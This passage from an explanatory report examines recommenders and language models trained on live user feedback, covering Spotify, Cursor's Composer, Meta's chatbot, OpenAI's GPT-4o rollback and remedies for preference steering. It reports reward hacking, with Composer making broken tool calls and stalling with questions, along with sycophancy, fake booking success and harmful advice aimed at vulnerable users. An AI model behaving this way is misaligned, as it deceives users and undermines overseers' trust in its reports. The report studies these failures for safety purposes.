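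In a test, personalized recommendations raised podcast plays by 28.9%, from about 7.7 per hundred users to 9.9. Nearly all of the increase came from more people trying a podcast, and those who would have tried one anyway listened to slightly fewer. Among people who listened to any podcast, the choices of those given personalized recommendations were 11.5% less varied by category, as measured by Shannon entropy. Different listeners' choices also became less alike. The system did not update its recommendations during the test, so none of these changes came from online learning.

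Plays that began outside the Home page also rose, by 10.5%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. A simpler explanation is that Spotify hid the shelf once someone had played or followed a podcast, so a person who enjoyed the first episode would often have had to find another through search or their library. Those plays would count as listening outside Home even if the person's tastes had not changed.

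The differences between the groups shrank quickly during the eleven-week follow-up, and some disappeared. Spotify briefly removed the shelf after the experiment, then gave everyone the personalized version in late May. The two groups saw podcast content on Home about equally often during this time, so the follow-up was similar to Google's post-period. Two weeks of different recommendations seem to have had little lasting effect on what these people listened to, though the fall in podcast promotion on Home may have made any remaining effect harder to detect.

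The effect lasted on the Chinese platform, where the recommender kept learning, and faded on Spotify, where the recommendations were fixed. It is unclear whether continued learning explains the difference, because the experiments also differed in their content, users and follow-up conditions, and nobody has varied the speed of learning while keeping everything else the same.

### Fifty comics in half an hour

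In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's ratings stay as fixed as the proofs behind simple bandits assume. They paid online workers to read 50 newspaper comics from five series and rate each from 1 to 9. The analysis covers the 316 people who passed attention checks.

One of four bandit algorithms chose the next series for 164 of these participants, based on their earlier ratings, and another 74 chose for themselves. The test of whether ratings are fixed used the remaining 78, who read the comics in a set order. Forty of them rotated through the series, while the other 38 read ten comics in a row from each series. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have matched if ratings depended only on the comics.

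Three of the five series scored higher in rotation: liberal political cartoons by 0.57 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84), conservative ones by 0.45 and a family strip by 0.29. Daily comics readers preferred the blocks and less frequent readers preferred the rotation, but each subgroup had only 16 to 23 members in each order. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the method resamples each rating separately and doesn't account for some people rating everything highly.

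A learner that assumed fixed ratings could therefore misjudge a series because of when it showed the comics. Boredom may fully explain the effect, since few people normally read 50 comics in a sitting. The experiment did not test whether readers' tastes had changed by the next day. For infrequent readers, repetition lowered the reward, the opposite of the self-reinforcing interest in many of the simulations described earlier. A recommender that learned to vary its comics for these readers would get more reward without changing their tastes.

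### New choices from old preferences

People's choices can also change because they learn what they like. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model this in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* In their model, a person's true preferences are fixed, but the person does not know them and has to estimate them from experience. If someone starts watching documentaries after a recommender suggests one, they may have always liked documentaries without knowing it.

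The provider can still influence this person by controlling what they learn. Suppose the person believes a comedy is worth 4 to them and a documentary 2, but each is really worth 3. If the provider always offers one of each together, the person expects 6, gets 6 on average, and has no reason to correct either belief. Offering them separately would correct both beliefs soonest. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider that does not know these errors can slow learning most by offering combinations of items that have already been popular together.

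A recommender could raise clicks by helping people discover their tastes, or keep clicks high by preventing them from discovering their tastes, even if the tastes themselves didn't change. In both cases, people's later behaviour would affect the learner's reward.

### A test that could reveal steering

A convincing test of whether a system steers its users for reward might go as follows:

1. Build two recommenders with the same design, inputs, starting data and amount of exploration. Train one on immediate reward only and the other on reward summed over months.
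2. Randomly assign users to the two recommenders, or to a third group whose feed ignores their reactions, and leave them there for several months.
3. Give everybody the same neutral feed, such as random items from a fixed pool, and record what they choose. Include the people who stopped using the service, perhaps by paying them to return.

In the second step, each recommender should train only on its own users' reactions. If they shared data, the myopic one would learn from people whom the long-horizon one had changed. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) examines designs that keep the data separate, and reports that many algorithms perform worse with less training data. Groups of equal size would at least give both recommenders a similar handicap.

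During the test, the company would also have to stop using live results to choose between versions, since that could act like the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

Suppose that, on the neutral feed, the long-horizon group clicked more on the kinds of items that had brought its recommender the most reward. This would show that training for later reward had changed users' behaviour in a way that increased reward. The change might still be a side effect of better recommendations, and the recommender's choices during the experiment could help to show whether it was. A strong sign of steering would be that the recommender gave up early clicks only with readers it could polarize, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

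The neutral feed could also help distinguish changed tastes from new discoveries. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, people who get enough varied experience eventually learn accurately what they like, whatever they saw before. The groups' choices should then converge. If they still differed after a long neutral period, it would be more likely that the tastes themselves had changed.

No published experiment appears to have combined these steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* comes closest. It compared myopic and long-horizon rankers on YouTube, but did not end with a neutral feed. Google's advertising studies had the post-period but did not compare learners with different horizons.

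Spotify optimized one part of its recommender for results months away, and *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports substantial gains from doing so. The paper notes that short-term optimization is often the norm in the field, and finds that the most direct way of estimating long-term value is extremely noisy.

Noise would affect the neutral feed too. If each person saw one random story, an experiment would need about 3,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in clicks from 12.5% to 15%, as in the invented news page. Detecting a rise to 12.625% would take about 1.1 million in each group. Showing each person more stories would reduce these numbers but prolong the poor recommendations. The largest platforms have enough users for such a test, and outside researchers would almost certainly need their help to run it.

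## What happens when language models learn from live users?

Most language models stop learning before release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the typical model a "static artifact" that gains nothing from its users. The best-documented exception is Composer, a coding agent from the company Cursor. In March 2026, Cursor was retraining it on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

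A language model writes its own output instead of choosing from existing items as a recommender does, so it has many more ways to earn reward, including some its designers didn't anticipate. Two of these appeared during Composer's live training. Meta and OpenAI have also trained chatbots on users' reactions, though in occasional updates rather than continuously, and both companies ended up with sycophantic models.

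### A new version every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete tasks that programmers describe. Much of its training takes place in simulation. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the simulated tasks use the same tools as real sessions and imitate them as closely as possible. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. The simulated computer is also imperfect, and Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment.

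Live training avoids both problems by using real sessions. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).
2. A data pipeline converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
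5. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

Monolith sends out new embeddings faster than Cursor releases new models, but a general pattern in how people respond can reach every user sooner at Cursor, because each Cursor release updates all of the model's weights.

The short cycle also keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, because users react to almost the same model that training then updates. With older data, Cursor would need a correction like YouTube's ratio of new to old probabilities. A recommendation needs only one such ratio, but an agent's response can contain thousands of tokens, each with its own ratio, and these ratios are multiplied together. If the new version gave each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old version did, the correction would multiply that response's weight by about 21,000.

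Jackson and colleagues add that training on old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose users like slightly shorter explanations. With fresh data, the reward for brevity disappears once the explanations get too short, because users are now reacting to the short ones. A month-old batch contains only the longer explanations, so training on it would keep favouring brevity. Even on-policy feedback is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of it to improve its model.

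In an A/B test, live training of Composer 1.5 increased edits that persisted in the user's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response delay by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or starting rates, so it is hard to judge how much users would notice.

The rewards that Jackson and colleagues describe are based on how users respond to a suggested edit, typically within an hour, not on how they work months later. They expect feedback to come later as agents take on longer tasks and people check in only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

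### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Composer acts on a computer through *tool calls*, which are structured instructions such as a request to read a file. Malformed calls fail, and Cursor originally discarded examples containing them from the training data. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for those examples, and it learned to make malformed calls on tasks that it was likely to fail.

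Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that Composer has a 20% chance of getting right, a genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call scores 0 because training ignores it, so it is the better choice. On a task with a 90% chance of success, a genuine attempt is better because it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average.

Training could produce this pattern without directly rewarding broken calls. On hard tasks, failures keep lowering the probability of a genuine attempt. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, the probability of a broken call rises, and no negative example lowers it again. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. Under the invented rule, a broken call would then earn −1, and even a poor attempt would be better.

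The other hack was subtler because it exaggerated a habit of good programmers, asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. The editing rate would have dropped sharply if staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

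A mild version of this hack could even improve one of the A/B results. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 60 are easy and 40 are risky, and users keep 95% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones. If Composer attempts them all, 77 of its 100 edits persist. If it answers half of the risky requests with a question, 67 of its 80 edits persist. The share of edits that persist rises from 77% to 84%, although users end up with less working code. Cursor's 2.28% would therefore be easier to interpret alongside the editing rate.

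### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage from data collection to the reward formula can contain a mistake. But they argue that it also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Jackson and colleagues write that because real users want their work done, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

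This is partly right. A programmer whose request ended in a broken tool call still had unfinished work and could complain or switch to another model, whereas a simulated task has no user to complain. But users' reactions, as Cursor measured them, did not correct either hack, because the pipeline discarded the examples with broken calls and recorded no penalty for the questions. Staff noticed the hack involving questions while tracking how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor discovered the one involving broken calls.

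Staff can monitor a simulation in the same way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model has to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a cache left by a code-checking tool and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Both workarounds would have scored well, but Cursor's automated monitoring tools caught them without any users. During Composer 2's simulated training, engineers saw the model start leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and they sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits.

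Live users are probably most useful against reward hacks that hurt them in ways they quickly notice. Such hacks are easier to notice in programming than in most work, because bad code often fails to run. The argument for relying on users is weaker when they can't see the failure, and it doesn't hold when they like the result. Jackson and colleagues make the argument only for rewards that capture what users want, and both hacks they report arose where the reward didn't. Live training also exposes customers to a hack before engineers have fixed it.

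### Other coding tools that learn from use

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system at Tencent that suggests code at the programmer's cursor and learns from users' corrections instead of a score. The system records the code before and after the cursor and waits until the programmer moves on. Another language model then trims whatever code now sits between those two parts to a suitable length, and the system uses the result as the correct answer for training. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

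Composer's hacks would not work here, because there is no penalty to avoid. But the code treated as correct depends partly on what the model suggested. If a programmer accepts a mediocre suggestion and leaves it in place, the system trains on its own mediocre code. Programmers could also accept more suggestions because they had got used to the model's style. Dong and colleagues collected their data from developers at Tencent Cloud and found that the improvement carried over to outside users, which suggests that it did not come mostly from those developers getting used to the model.

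The next-edit feature in GitHub's Copilot assistant uses live feedback only to choose between finished models. GitHub trains the feature on editing sessions from internal volunteers and then on the judgements of a large reasoning model. It tests the most promising versions on a small share of real requests and compares how often people accept or hide the suggestions. Over one summer, nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model. A November release then succeeded, with an acceptance rate 26.5% higher. Selecting models on live results in this way could act as a weak outer loop of optimisation.

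Some developers leave the model's weights unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that instead store lessons in a memory. Their feedback can be as little as one bit, indicating whether a finished task ended in the correct state. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that systems that ignore the reward available after deployment will indefinitely perform worse than they could.

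Since Cursor described the five-hour cycle, SpaceX has bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build in November. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* introduces a model trained partly on trillions of tokens of recorded interactions between developers and agents. This is learning from logs, and it is unclear whether the live cycle has continued.

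### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages to add a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using these hearts to train the chatbot.

They first built a reward model to estimate the probability that a message will get a heart. They trained it on a million messages, chosen so that 10% had hearts, because a representative sample would have contained very few. Two other reward models, based on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The chatbot, a version of Llama 3, then wrote four responses to each prompt and trained on the one that scored best. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version of the experiment. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive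 one.

Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change (95% interval) | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 2.8% |

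The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that prompts are independent, although one person can send many. If it accounted for this, the aggressive version's gain would probably still be statistically significant, but the moderate version's might not be.

Alongside these gains, helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores also fell. The conflict with safety arises partly because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart, even when the refusal is appropriate.

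The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye before a conversation was over, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the model said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

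This hack can explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The rest of the gain most likely came from a warmer tone. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Whether the warmer tone counts as reward hacking depends on whether the people who gave the hearts were better off, which hearts don't measure.

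We would also expect these goodbyes from a myopic learner. The reward covered one response at a time, so the model was not penalized for ending a conversation in which it might have received more hearts. Counting hearts over the whole conversation would correct this, but it could also reward the model for keeping people talking.

Meta's chatbot was not learning continuously. Each training run took one or two days on logged data, and the test compared three finished versions.

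### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

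OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy they caused. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

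The offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company followed the users' response and released the model.

That A/B test was not an independent check on the reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up would do well in such a test. Wide release exposed the problem within days, which partly supports Cursor's argument about real users. But staff recognized the problem from early use and internal signals, whereas the ratings had favored the model.

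Like Meta's, this was a periodic update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, and users' ratings did not change the model between updates.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Researchers had warned about this kind of training before either episode. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all settings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users whose reactions came from other language models, and training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

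They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked it to book a trip, the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
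- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a group in which harmful replies could please only 2% of users. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans in the vulnerable 2% and gave everybody else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on describing the vulnerable users as gullible.

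A small minority of vulnerable users is enough to teach a language model harmful behavior, because the model can treat people differently. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that a harmful reply earns a reward of 1 from them and −1 from anyone else. If the model couldn't tell users apart and gave everyone harmful replies, its average reward would be 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage those replies. A model that can tell them apart can give harmful replies only to the 2%, which earns it reward from them without losing any from the other 98%.

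Average measures can miss this. If 80% of replies to the vulnerable 2% of users were harmful, only 1.6% of all replies would be. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no harmful replies. Average satisfaction would rise because the vulnerable users were giving better ratings. A standard benchmark might not detect the behaviour, since its questions may not contain the cues that trigger it. In the 2% experiment, scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a vulnerable 2% would be 10 million people.

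These experiments give unusually direct evidence on whether reward caused the harmful behaviour. The model was safe before training, became harmful as its reward rose, and was harmful only to users who rewarded it. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed similar problems. Adding safety data to training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings and failed in others.

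It is harder to tell whether the models intended to manipulate anyone. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and sometimes showed a willingness to deceive people for their supposed benefit. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

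The main weakness of the study by Williams and colleagues is that no real people took part. They cite a concurrent user study by Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who judge their answers. The later episodes at Meta and OpenAI involved real users and fit the milder findings, since both models became more agreeable or affectionate when rewarded for it. Neither company reported whether its model had treated vulnerable users differently. Meta broke its results down by type of conversation, which would not show whether the model treated a small group of users within each type differently.

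### Has any of this changed users?

The documented hacks in systems with real users exploited how companies measured feedback. Composer avoided penalties by producing examples that were discarded and by asking questions, which were not penalized. Meta's chatbot copied the farewells that tend to accompany heart reactions. The sycophantic GPT-4o seems to have exploited the fact that people can rate a response highly even when it isn't good for them. All of this could happen even if users' preferences never changed.

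Williams and colleagues' advice experiment comes closer to user tampering. The model's first reply affected whether the simulated person did something harmful, and the experience raised that person's later ratings in the same conversation, so the model could get higher ratings by changing what the user did. But the researchers built that link into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which might reward more gradual influence, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than one or two steps did.

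In Meta's data, people who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. Those whose share was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. People who enjoy a chatbot would give more hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes anyone return. Even if it did, the aggressive version raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which at the same ratio would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

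Cursor's results are also ambiguous, since fewer dissatisfied messages and more surviving edits could mean either that the code was better or that programmers had become less careful about checking it. To tell these apart, Cursor could run an A/B test, then give both groups the same model and compare how closely they review its work. Google used the same approach with its adverts.

OpenAI nearly ran such a test by accident. After the rollback, everyone used the earlier GPT-4o again, including the people in the A/B test, who had used the sycophantic version for longer. If those people had then rated ordinary answers more harshly than other users did, or relied on ChatGPT more for personal decisions, that would have been evidence of a lasting change. OpenAI's account doesn't include this comparison. None of the other studies followed real users after their exposure to a model ended, so there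 is no evidence yet that training on live feedback has permanently changed a chatbot's users, and very little evidence against it.

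## Can the incentive be removed or the influence limited?

Without waiting for proof of harm, developers can reduce what a system gains by influencing people. The simplest way is to shorten the system's horizon, which removes the reward for influencing a user now to gain something later. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that a system that trains on five steps at a time can't learn a form of influence that takes ten.

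Krueger and colleagues found that a short horizon doesn't always work as intended. Short horizons also favour clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer ones. Even when a short horizon works as intended, it doesn't prevent the unplanned drift that many of the simulated recommenders caused. To limit that drift, a developer has to estimate how a recommender will change its users.

### Forecasting people's tastes

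Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose making that estimate before release, from the logs that platforms already keep. Their method learns how tastes change as follows:

1. A neural network reads what a person has seen and chosen so far, and guesses the person's current preferences u, a list of numbers.
2. A *choice model* turns the guess into a probability for each item x on the next page.
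3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what people chose.

The choice model is a standard one from economics:

P(x) ∝ (share of the page given to x) × e^(β x·u)

Here x·u is the engagement the person gets from the item, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it choose a page, and then they simulate the person's choice from that page, add the choice to the history and repeat. The network's successive guesses show how the person's tastes would change.

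The researchers name two *safe shifts* that they somewhat trust and treat large departures from them as a warning, without trying to define which changes are good. One safe shift is no change. The other, which they call the natural shift, is the change that would happen under a recommender that picks at random. Ideally, they would compare people with someone who could look through all the content and choose freely. Random picks are a practical substitute because they at least remove the recommender's selection.

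The penalty for departing from a safe shift is

gap = Σ (engagement with the chosen item under the tastes the recommender produced − engagement with the same item under the safe tastes)

Suppose a platform can show someone ten football videos or ten cookery videos. The person starts out fond of cookery, but enough football would turn them into a keen fan. The engagement totals might be:

| | Football | Cookery |
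|---|---|---|
| Under the tastes the feed produces | 10 | 9 |
| Under the starting tastes | 3 | 9 |
| Under the tastes a random feed would produce | 4 | 8 |
| Sum | 17 | 26 |

A system that maximizes engagement chooses football, which scores 10 to cookery's 9. Football's gaps are 10 − 3 = 7 and 10 − 4 = 6, while cookery's are 0 and 1. Carroll and colleagues train their penalized recommender on the sum of the three rows, which ranks the options the same way as subtracting a third of each gap from engagement. This recommender chooses cookery, 26 to 17.

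They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users began near 130°, and the researchers made people's choices more predictable around two other directions, so that steering them there would pay. These are the average totals for each recommender:

| | Engagement | Under starting tastes | Under random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
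| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The myopic recommender scored 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon one, and the ordinary long-horizon one scored 35% worse than the myopic one. The ordinary long-horizon recommender moved nearly everyone's preferences to the same point. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

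The penalized recommender's high score is expected, because it was trained to maximize the same sum that the score measures. Its users' preferences are better evidence, since they stayed visibly closer to both safe shifts. However, its engagement was 30% lower than the long-horizon recommender's, which is a larger loss than the "slight expense" the paper describes and far more than most platforms would accept.

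Those figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. A real platform would have to rely on the learned forecast. When the researchers trained on the forecast instead, the penalized recommender still scored 15.52 against the true users. The unpenalized recommender scored 3.36, but the forecast estimated 7.17. The forecast also estimated the unpenalized recommender's engagement under random-feed tastes at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. The ranking of the two recommenders stayed the same, but the forecast overestimated the unpenalized one, which most needed checking.

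#### Is a random feed natural?

A random feed draws from whatever people have uploaded, so if most of the uploads are angry, the "natural" shift is towards anger. Random feeds also changed people's tastes in some of the simulations described earlier, and those changes would have counted as safe under this method. The method also penalizes welcome changes, such as when someone comes to love jazz through a good recommender but would not have done so through a random one. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

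The method also assumes a known choice model, but the same clicks can fit several accounts of a person's tastes. Suppose someone used to pick football over cookery 60% of the time and now picks it 80% of the time. If β stays at 1, the difference in engagement between the two must have grown from about 0.4 to 1.4. But if β has risen from 1 to about 3.4 because the person now clicks more carefully, their tastes haven't changed.

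In the simulation, a somewhat wrong choice model did little damage, and its error could be detected from its poor predictions of people's choices. A platform could run the same check, but it would miss a wrong model that predicted the same clicks as the right one.

### Ignoring reward that comes through changed tastes

The penalized objective still counts ordinary engagement, so influencing users can raise the score if it adds enough engagement to outweigh the penalty. In the cookery example, football would score higher if a converted fan's ten videos were worth more than 19. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to ignore the gain from influence, however large it is.

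They start from a causal diagram like Kasirzadeh and Evans's, in which a recommendation can reach later reward directly or through the user's preferences. They call preferences a *delicate* part of the world, meaning that it is hard to write down which values would be good and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. A *path-specific objective* scores each action by the reward it would bring if it affected everything except the delicate part:

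score(action) = expected reward, with preferences as they would have been under a default action

With a random feed as the default, this would in effect use only the third row of the football table, so cookery would win 8 to 4 even if football fans brought in a thousand times the engagement.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates every action as though the person were still on the path. The short path is then worth 0, so the agent takes the long one.

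If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path because it is already open. The agent responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but gains nothing by causing them. Similarly, a recommender could follow a reader's new interest in gardening without having an incentive to create it.

Farquhar and colleagues then returned to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had increased the drift in users' interests. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders get copied, computing it with the interests users would have had without the recommender's influence. They estimated those interests by using a random recommender, by assuming that each favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step, or by keeping the starting interests fixed. All three methods slowed the drift by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy,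 and added less than 15% to training time. Users' loyalty changed as much as before. The researchers intended this because they considered it fair for a recommender to earn loyalty through good service.

Interests still drifted a lot even under a completely random recommender, because this simulation makes people fonder of whatever they see. The researchers say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, because most people encounter influences from many directions. They add that the method would fail if the most interesting story for a person happened to be the one that radicalizes them.

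To compute the score, designers also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, predict how those parts would have developed otherwise, and work out how someone with those other tastes would have responded to each recommendation. Experiments can't show these responses beyond a single step, because the score combines the later pages that follow from one recommendation with the tastes that would have followed from another. An A/B test can produce either of these, but not a person who has both. Developers can simulate the combination, but then they are again relying on a learned model of their users.

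### Whose judgement should count?

Both remedies rely on a baseline, such as a person's earlier tastes or the tastes they would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues asked in 2024 whether any choice of baseline is neutral. They compared eight objectives for a system whose users' tastes can change, and found that each can either reward harmful influence or rule out nearly all useful action.

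Their example of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, illustrates the differences. The original Bob rates each conspiracy video at −100, and the converted Bob rates it at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The system has three steps, and the first video converts Bob.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best choice for the original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Three videos: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Rewards changing him |
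| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Three videos: 3 × 100 = 300 | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Nothing, since three videos score −300 | Locks in his first opinion |
| Natural shifts | That of the Bob who would exist without the system | Nothing | Can't value improvements beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, with his natural development left unchanged | Nothing | Leaves little room to act |
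| Myopic | Bob's now, for one step | Nothing, since one video scores −100 | Allows clickbait |
| Privileged | That of whichever Bob the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Needs a contested moral choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders that maximize long-run clicks come closest to the first objective, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Under six of the eight objectives, the system does not influence Bob if the designer picks the original Bob as the privileged one, which might suggest that the problem is easy.

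The problem looks harder if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. He would return to his old views if the videos stopped. A system that maximizes initial reward would keep showing them, since each earns a reward of 100 under his initial views, and would convert him again if he ever recovered. Retraining on his latest opinions wouldn't necessarily help, because he would ask for more videos each time. The natural-shifts objective does better, because the system would show one more video and then stop, since Bob would have changed his mind by the second step without the system.

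The natural-shifts objective also fails in a case the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He will pursue poetry only if his AI assistant encourages him, and he will hate it once he is a poet. Without encouragement, he would go on longing to write, so the initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives both favor encouraging him. He becomes a different person and is miserable at every step. The assistant has no direct incentive to change his preferences, but it changes them by pursuing what he used to want. The 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives resemble the natural-shifts objective, so they share this weakness.

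The researchers' own proposal, *ParetoUD*, permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it requires one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This allows influence that every version would welcome, such as teaching a skill that both the earlier and later selves value. But the original Bob objects to any video, so the system may do nothing. If that happens often, the researchers suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

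No formula can decide from the ratings alone whether to favor the earlier or the later self. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the ratings could stay the same, but most people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either keep to changes that nobody could object to, which may be very few, or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable.

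The researchers use these toy cases to show that each objective can fail, not to estimate how often it would. A cautious objective might work well enough for a feed with little influence. The formalism also gives people no direct way to say which changes in themselves they would be happy with, such as coming to like opera, and which they wouldn't, such as becoming angrier.

### Asking people instead of counting clicks

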